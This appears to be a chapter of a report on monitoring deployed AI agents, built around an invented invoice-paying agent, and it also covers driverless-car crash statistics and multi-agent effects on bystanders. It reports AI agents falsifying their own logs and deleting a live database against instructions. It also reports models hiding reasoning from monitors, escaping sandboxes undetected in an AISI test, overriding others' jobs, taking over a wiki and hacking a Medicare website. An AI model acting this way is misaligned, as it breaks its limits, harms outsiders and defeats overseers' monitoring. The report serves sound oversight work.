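### What to monitor and who can see it

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. The table paraphrases the report's questions and applies them to the invoice agent.

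| Category | Question | Example | Who is best placed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How many payments are wrong | The firm |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How often the bank connection fails overnight | The firm and its software suppliers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether the clerk can tell why the agent held a payment | The firm |
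| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether forged invoices get through | The firm and the model's developer |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether the payment records satisfy tax law | The firm and its auditors |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether agents at many firms pay small suppliers late | Researchers or regulators with data from many firms |

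Nobody can see all of this alone. The model's developer may know how it behaves for thousands of customers but not whether this firm's paper arrived, while the firm knows about the paper but can't inspect the model. They could share their logs, but logs may contain personal data, and the developer's privacy commitments to business customers may prevent sharing.

CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Two people sorted the comments and excerpts by theme. CAISI's report gives total attendance as over 250, though its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. It lists the problems practitioners raised but doesn't measure how common or serious they are. The literature review stopped in June 2025, so it predates most agents now in use.

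The practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring and weren't sure who should do it or who should fix the problem after an incident. Correct labels for live cases often arrive late or not at all. Incident databases each use their own criteria, which makes it hard to learn from other companies' failures. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so Rao and colleagues think researchers may have neglected them.

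### Logs and automatic checks

The firm can investigate only what it has recorded. For each invoice, it should record the file as it arrived, the versions of the model, prompt and tools, every action and its result, any reasoning the agent wrote, and the name of anyone who overrode a check. It should also log decisions not to pay, because an agent that wrongly ignores an invoice takes no action for a monitor to detect. A single reference number should link the entries in the mailbox, ledger and bank, since logs scattered across systems are otherwise hard to piece together.

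The agent must not be able to edit this log. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own records. The log will also hold suppliers' bank details, so the firm has to limit who can read the log and how long it keeps those details.

The monitor that takes the least compute is a programmatic check that runs before an action takes effect. It can hold any payment that exceeds the nightly limit or goes to an account that isn't on file. Such limits should also be enforced outside the prompt, because an agent can violate its instructions. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from April 2026 in which a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's live database, although its instructions forbade destructive operations.

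### Reading the whole trajectory

Some failures are visible only across several steps. For example, the payment for "invoice 1041" looks normal until someone compares it with the earlier payment for invoice 1047 and sees that there was only one delivery. Evaluators can have a model read the trajectory for such problems, much as a model judge does in a test.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four sources of evidence about an agent: its actions, its written reasoning, its internal computations and its messages to other agents. Taylor (2026), summarising the underlying research in *Loss of Oversight*, describes written reasoning as the most informative of these at present. Monitoring actions provides a minimum level of oversight when an act is obviously harmful. Some products have begun to use simple detectors that read a model's internal state, but more advanced methods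 aren't ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

The invoice agent's reasoning might show that it couldn't read the last digit of the invoice number and guessed. But the reasoning might also omit this, as models' reasoning often omitted their cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

### Ten wrong payments in 10,000

Suppose 10 of the month's 10,000 payments are wrong, and the monitor flags 80% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones. It will flag 8 wrong payments and about 200 correct ones, so only one alert in 26 is for a wrong payment. At five minutes per alert, the clerk would spend more than 17 hours a month checking alerts, nearly all of it on correct payments.

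Catching all 10 wrong payments would add only two real alerts, while halving the false alarm rate would remove about 100 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 1,250 correct payments.

A second stage of review can help because it covers only the flagged payments, so it can use evidence that would be too slow or expensive to collect for all 10,000. Suppose a second reviewer checks each alert against the delivery records and passes on 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. The table shows what then reaches the clerk.

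| Set-up | Wrong payments flagged | Correct payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 8 | 200 |
| Monitor and second stage | 7.2 | 10 |
| More sensitive monitor (catches 95%, with 5% false alarms) and second stage | 8.6 | 25 |

Adding the second stage cuts the clerk's alerts from 208 to about 17, but it also discards some real ones. The firm can compensate by making the monitor more sensitive. The two stages together then catch slightly more wrong payments than the original monitor did alone, with about a sixth of the alerts.

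These numbers depend on the reviewer judging every alert equally well. A reviewer who relies on the same blurred scan as the agent may dismiss the alerts that matter. Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss alerts, as Anthropic's did with some of the warnings about its training environments.

### A runtime verifier on real calls

Pitis and colleagues built a small model that checks an agent's output against a long list of rules, each phrased as a question such as "Did the assistant ask the user for a reference number?" It processes the conversation once, then labels each rule separately as satisfied, violated or not applicable. On one graphics processor, it checked 1,000 rules against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds, fast enough to use while an agent is working.

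On DynaBench, a set of 543 test dialogues with about 14 rules each, the small verifier caught 95% of the dialogues that broke a rule, and 83% of its alerts were correct. A larger model that read all the rules caught 89%, and 96% of its alerts were correct. The two worked best together, when the small verifier picked the three rules most likely to have been broken and the larger model judged only those. The combination scored 0.946 on F1, a measure that balances missed violations against false alarms, compared with 0.885 for the small verifier and 0.922 for the larger model. This second stage helped most when there were many rules. With ten or fewer, the larger model alone did slightly better than the combination.

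The alerts were so often correct partly because about half of the dialogues contained a violation. The published figures imply that the small verifier flagged nearly 19% of the dialogues without one. At that rate, the invoice firm would get about 1,900 false alarms a month from its 9,990 correct payments.

Results on real conversations were worse. In 50 calls about insurance benefits, even the best version of the verifier approved about 20% of the true violations, mostly with high confidence, so a second stage limited to doubtful verdicts added little. Having someone review the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts raised the share of violating calls with at least one violation caught from 84.7% to 87.4%. Comparing several copies of the verifier wouldn't have caught every violating call either, because three separately trained copies all missed the same 4 of the 37. To catch them all,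 a reviewer would have had to read every call without an alert, about a third of the total.

Fifty calls are too few to give a precise error rate, and nobody has tested the verifier against agents trained to get past it. Pitis and colleagues recommend using it to monitor agents and to refer cases to a more careful reviewer, but not as the only safeguard.

### Why monitoring may get harder

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well someone can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. For its May 2026 report, AISI interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. It concluded that existing methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on features of those systems that may not last. For example, future models might reason in an internal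 form that people can't read. The experts disagreed about whether such models will replace today's, and about whether monitoring and controlling an agent's actions will be enough to prevent harm.

Those were mostly forecasts, but AISI has since published measurements. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

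The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The more a model can work out without writing anything down, the less a monitor has to read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI instructed them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The result doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

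AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. Because this was a pre-release version following instructions with its safeguards turned off, the test measures what the model can do, not how likely it is to do it unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

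### Audits, reports and incident reviews

A monitor can miss mistakes it wasn't designed to find, so the firm should also have people check a random sample of payments. These audits will seldom find a rare error. If 10 of 10,000 payments are wrong, a random audit of 100 has a 9.6% chance of finding at least one, and the firm would have to audit about 2,600 to raise that to 95%. Random audits are much better at finding common errors. If an update caused the agent to get 5% of payments wrong, an audit of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one, even if the monitor flagged none of them.

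Audits are also a slow way to measure how many wrong payments the monitor misses. After it has flagged 8 of the 10 wrong payments, two remain among almost 9,800 unflagged payments, and an audit of 100 of those would find one about 2% of the time. Planting test invoices with known errors is more efficient, as long as the bank can't pay them.

The firm's staff may notice problems that neither the monitor nor the auditor is looking for. A warehouse worker may know that a delivery never came. But participants in the CAISI workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The firm might learn more by sending each buyer a monthly list of payments and asking whether the goods arrived. People outside the firm are harder to reach and may not know that an agent was involved.

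When someone finds a wrong payment, the firm should hold similar payments and preserve the logs. It then has to look for other cases and work out why its checks failed. After the second payment for invoice 1047, the firm has to search every blurred scan, not only those from the same supplier. It should also add several variations of the case to its tests, because an agent that handles invoice 1047 correctly next time may still misread another invoice.

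AISI had to make changes of this kind after agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the organisation paused its highest-risk tests, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design. AISI had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

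### Drift and feedback loops

An agent's error rate can change even if the firm doesn't change the agent. Suppliers adopt new invoice layouts, fraudsters try new tricks, and a software provider may update the model. Engineers use the term "drift" for both these changes and the decline in performance that may follow.

The number of alerts is a poor measure of drift. If wrong payments doubled from 10 to 20 a month, the monitor in the earlier example would raise about 216 alerts instead of 208, a difference that ordinary monthly variation would hide. Confirmed errors would rise from 8 to 16, which is easier to notice, but the clerk would have to investigate all the alerts to find them.

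Some errors take months to discover, so the firm should also monitor the agent's inputs. A jump in the share of scanned invoices is a good reason to label a new sample and measure the error rates again, although it doesn't prove that the agent is making more mistakes.

In a feedback loop, the system's output affects the input that it or its monitor receives later. Suppose the agent accepts a fraudster's account number as a supplier's new one and saves it in the supplier's file. The check that compares each payment with the account on file will then approve every later payment to the fraudster and hold any payment to the supplier's real account. The firm can break this loop by requiring a person to confirm any change to the file.

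People can be part of the loop too. A clerk who sees 25 false alarms for every real one may start closing alerts without reading them. If the firm then treats closed alerts as correct payments and uses them to adjust the monitor, the monitor will learn to ignore real errors. Rewarding developers for reducing alerts creates a similar problem, because the easiest way to do that may be to make the monitor less sensitive. Workshop participants called this danger Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people treat it as a target.

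### Legal duties

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act also requires automatic logging, monitoring after release and reporting of serious incidents, generally within 15 days. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these rules are unlikely to apply to the invoice firm.

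Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents. They normally have 15 days, but only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Several states have also passed laws about independent checks on AI systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list these as of October 2026:

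| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Lets verification bodies apply for state recognition, but doesn't require any company to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved bodies, whose findings can support a company in civil cases |
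| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of whether such bodies would be useful |

Of these laws, only the one in Illinois requires AI companies to undergo a check, and it concerns catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require assessments of very large developers every six months.

### Independent verification bodies

The main argument for independent verification is that a company monitoring its own system has an interest in the result. The company also controls what outsiders can see. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers limiting evaluators' access to information and giving them very little time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to employees', but disputes soon followed over what the evaluators may publish.

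Outsiders can also examine how a company works. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit, which mainly examines a system's results after release, from assurance, which also examines how people build and run the system throughout its life. The researchers tried their assurance method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help. The two trials revealed problems specific to each system, but neither they nor the study's six expert interviews show that assurance makes systems safer.

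One objection is that formally independent evaluators may have little independence in practice. Few people are qualified, and many of them share professional and social circles with the developers' staff. If companies choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators also have a reason not to upset them. Kalkar and three colleagues propose a common fund that would separate payment from the choice of evaluator. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the idea, but they acknowledge that much of the knowledge needed to design such a system doesn't exist yet. An official seal of approval could therefore give customers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

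Verification also goes out of date. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a specific version of a system in a specific setting, and that evaluators should reassess it after a significant change. They also say that where the risks are low, a company's own testing or existing rules may be enough without an independent check. For the invoice firm, a certificate for the underlying model would reveal little about duplicate payments. The firm's financial auditor could test a sample of payments against delivery records without waiting for a new institution.

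## Measuring effects on people who do not use the system

An audit of the invented firm's payments protects the firm. If the agent pays a supplier three weeks late, or emails the supplier's bank details to a competitor, the firm may lose nothing, so its auditor has little reason to check for these harms. The supplier is a third party, which means the agent affects it even though it neither runs nor uses the agent.

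Ordinary scores tend to miss effects on third parties because a task states what the user wants and the verifier checks whether the user got it. After release, developers hear mostly from customers, because a harmed third party may not know who built the agent. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents and found that 30 clearly described effects on third parties, but only 2 clearly described a way to repair the effects of an action, and only 1 clearly described a way to contest an action. The document that described a way to contest an action was about designing contestable AI in general, not about a working agent.

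### Who the invoice agent affects

| Who | What might happen | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier with a correct invoice | The agent holds the invoice and pays late | The firm's payment dates |
| The supplier's office staff | They spend hours answering the agent's queries | The supplier's records, if anyone logs the time |
| A supplier whose bank details the agent reveals | A fraudster uses them months later | The agent's sent mail, and later the supplier's losses |
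| A supplier that a fraudster impersonates | It goes unpaid while the firm believes it has paid | The supplier's complaint |
| A stranger who receives a mistaken payment | The bank freezes their account during an inquiry | The bank's records |

Some of these things also happened when the clerk made the payments. The agent's effect on an outsider is therefore a difference:

effect = outsider's outcome with the agent − outsider's outcome without it

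Only one of the two outcomes, with the agent or without it, happens, so the evaluator has to estimate the other. The outcome without the agent should be based on whatever would have replaced it, which here is the clerk, including the clerk's mistakes.

An average effect can hide harm to some people. Suppose a firm starts using an AI system to process invoices. Afterward, 180 suppliers that send typed invoices get paid six days sooner than before, while 20 small suppliers that send scans wait 14 days longer. On average, suppliers get paid four days sooner. The firm should report the two groups separately, especially since small suppliers may be less able to wait.

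### Ways to estimate the difference

In a simulated environment, a state check can cover every record and list each change to something that doesn't belong to the user. But it finds only harms that leave a record in the simulation. For example, a list of sent emails doesn't show how long recipients spent answering them.

An evaluator can also simulate the bystanders and include their outcomes in the score. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) does this with a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient can get an appointment only if the agent moves another patient's. A run succeeds only if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. For the invoice agent, a model could play a supplier that sends reminders and eventually stops delivering. Such a test is good for discovering kinds of harm, but it gives weak evidence of how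 often each kind will occur, because real suppliers may behave differently.

A staggered rollout measures real outcomes. The firm could randomly assign its suppliers to groups, switch one group to the agent each month, and compare the switched groups with those still waiting. This separates the agent's effect from seasonal changes, as long as the groups don't affect each other. Suppose the agent pays its suppliers five days sooner, which leaves the account short, so the clerk pays the waiting suppliers three days later. The comparison would show a benefit of eight days, although the agent's suppliers gained only five and the others lost three.

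Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but their number depends on how many people know where to complain. If a quarter of the suppliers with a grievance complain, five complaints mean about 20 grievances. The firm can estimate that share by phoning a random sample of suppliers. Without that estimate, it can't tell whether a rise in complaints means more harm or a better complaint form.

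Records of injuries or losses are more useful when they come with a denominator, such as the number of payments made or miles driven. Ten late payments would be a poor result out of 100 and a good one out of 10,000.

### Driverless cars

Measurements of this kind are most developed in road safety, because police and insurers already record crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo's competitors don't publish this figure, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

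A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Human Progress reports that the study found 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists than human drivers would have had.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since made an independent comparison. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read operators' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways.

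Other comparisons use different outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites one based on insurance claims, and Waymo publishes running totals, the latest of which go up to June 2026.

| Data | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer |
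| IIHS preprint | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS preprint | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Waymo's running totals | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% fewer |
| Waymo's running totals | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

These outcomes combine harm to passengers with harm to people outside the car. The IIHS sample is too small to show the effect on pedestrians and cyclists alone. It contains one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, and the confidence interval for cyclists runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to 269% more. The sample is also too small to compare death rates. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

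Waymo's totals are much more informative about people outside the cars. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians and 9 with cyclists, while human drivers would have had about 93 and about 65, respectively. The best evidence on these people therefore comes from the company that runs the cars, though Waymo lists the federal reports it used so that others can repeat the analysis.

### Disputes over the comparison

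The result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. For most of the IIHS study period, operators had to report almost any contact, while human drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police. Counting all 372 reports about Waymo cars with no human operator would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, almost double the human rate.

The IIHS researchers judged 308 of the 372 crashes too minor to report. But across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor, 42% of the borderline ones and 68% of those they judged reportable. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. But those shares imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same shares applied to Waymo's driverless cars, the company's rate would still be far below the human rate, by about 59% instead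 of 68%.

Waymo instead raises the human crash rate, because it assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%.

The human crash rate used for comparison also depends on the area chosen. IIHS puts it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for the San Francisco area, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. It is reassuring that both analyses favour Waymo despite such different baselines, with 76% fewer injury crashes in the IIHS data and 90% fewer in Waymo's.

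Nearly half of the cars in the 64 IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. But a cyclist hit by a car is no safer because the car is empty, so a study of people who do not use the system should count injuries outside the vehicle separately.

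Jang also found a problem with the operators' written reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but an AI model that read the reports identified it as such in only 7. A similar problem arises when a judge relies on an agent's account of its own work.

Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that human drivers set far too low a standard for driverless cars. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or distracted. An estimate of what happens when driverless cars replace the drivers now on the road should include them, but a car can beat that average and still be less safe than it could be.

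Even with a lower crash rate per mile, driverless taxis could increase the total miles driven, for example by travelling empty between passengers or replacing journeys on foot. If their crash rate were 68% lower than human drivers', they would have to drive about three times as many miles as the human drivers they replaced before total crashes rose.

### Counting benefits as well as harms

An evaluator who looked only for harm would record Waymo's 7 injury crashes with pedestrians and leave out the roughly 87 that its cars appear to have avoided. The people who benefited don't know they did, so they can't speak up for the technology. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths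 that human drivers cause.

This is a strong reason to estimate benefits as carefully as harms, but not to report only the net result. The pedestrians who benefit are not the ones the cars hit. Similarly, at the invoice firm, faster payment for most suppliers doesn't compensate the one whose bank details the agent gave away. A company that reported only the net figure could also neglect a fault it might easily fix, such as one that occurs only near schools.

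### Effects that appear only in the aggregate

Sometimes each agent serves its own user reasonably well and the group still does badly. Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in which people shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code, and tested up to five models in each of these four settings. The teams produced worse results for the group in all four.

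The gap was largest for the computing budget, which was too small to run all the jobs that the 4 to 16 researchers had for overnight. With Claude Opus 5, the shared agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in large teams never acted.

The group score also did not reflect harm to individuals. Agents running some of the other models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so an evaluator who looked only at the group score would have preferred them.

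In the group orders and bookings, one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The shared agent honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs, that agent had not read it before ordering. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the request was honoured in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the block.

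Other fixes worked in other settings. At the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the success of the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. Separate agents therefore don't always do worse, but strangers' agents that meet on a public website won't have common instructions or a leader. The researchers also designed the scenarios to create conflict. They compared separate agents with a shared one but didn't test people making the same arrangements themselves, so the study doesn't show how either compares with not using agents.

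Averages across agents can miss such effects. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave the nine agents in each group either the same number or different numbers in their prompts. With one model, Sol, the agents chose one option almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But groups with different numbers finished an average of 7.25 of eight shared jobs, while groups with the same number finished 5.12.

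The burden on open-source maintainers can build up in the same way. Suppose a maintainer receives 40 AI-written patches a week that pass the tests, spends 15 minutes reviewing each and rejects half of them, roughly the share in METR's study. The reviews take ten hours a week, including five on patches the project won't use. Each sender loses little from a rejection, and no benchmark score includes the maintainer's time. Shi and DiFranzo note that undoing a bad merge doesn't give reviewers their time back.

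Website operators have been affected more directly. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports that OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in the spring of 2026 and that the takeover stayed secret for weeks. As in the attack on Hugging Face, the affected organisation had not asked the agents to do anything.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent had been researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. A verifier that read only the agent's answer might have passed the run.

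| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |

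OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency. It took up to 54 days to record the breach, and at least 29 more to email the agency. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but not the second. OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days later. Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

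OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. This finding came from the company's own review, so it is weaker evidence than a finding from an independent investigation. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of its public products.

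### Consent, notice and a way to object

The breach happened during training and evaluation, so the test harmed an outsider. Nobody at Services Australia had agreed to take part. Evaluators should use a copy of a website when that is enough for the test, and block access to the real one. Otherwise, they need the owner's permission and a contact who can stop the test.

Individual consent isn't always possible. A driverless taxi company can't ask every pedestrian for permission, so public authorities have to decide on their behalf what risk is acceptable. The invoice firm could ask its suppliers before a staggered rollout, but if those who send blurred scans are more likely to refuse, the agent will look better than it would with all suppliers included. The firm should respect the refusals and report which kinds of supplier the results leave out.

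People also need to know that an agent has affected them. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an outsider may need only four pieces of information: what the agent did that involved them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. They also recommend a reference number that links the notice to the agent's log. The firm could put all this in each email that rejects an invoice, but it shouldn't send the whole log, because the log contains other suppliers' details.

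A supplier's complaint needs to reach a person who can look at evidence beyond the agent's summary, overrule the agent and release the payment. The firm can test this process much as it tests a verifier. It could ask 20 cooperating suppliers to contest planted errors and 20 to contest correct decisions, then measure how many cases the reviewer gets right and how long each supplier waits for an answer. For the suppliers with planted errors, it should also measure how long the money takes to arrive, because a supplier that wins its appeal may still be unable to pay its staff until then.
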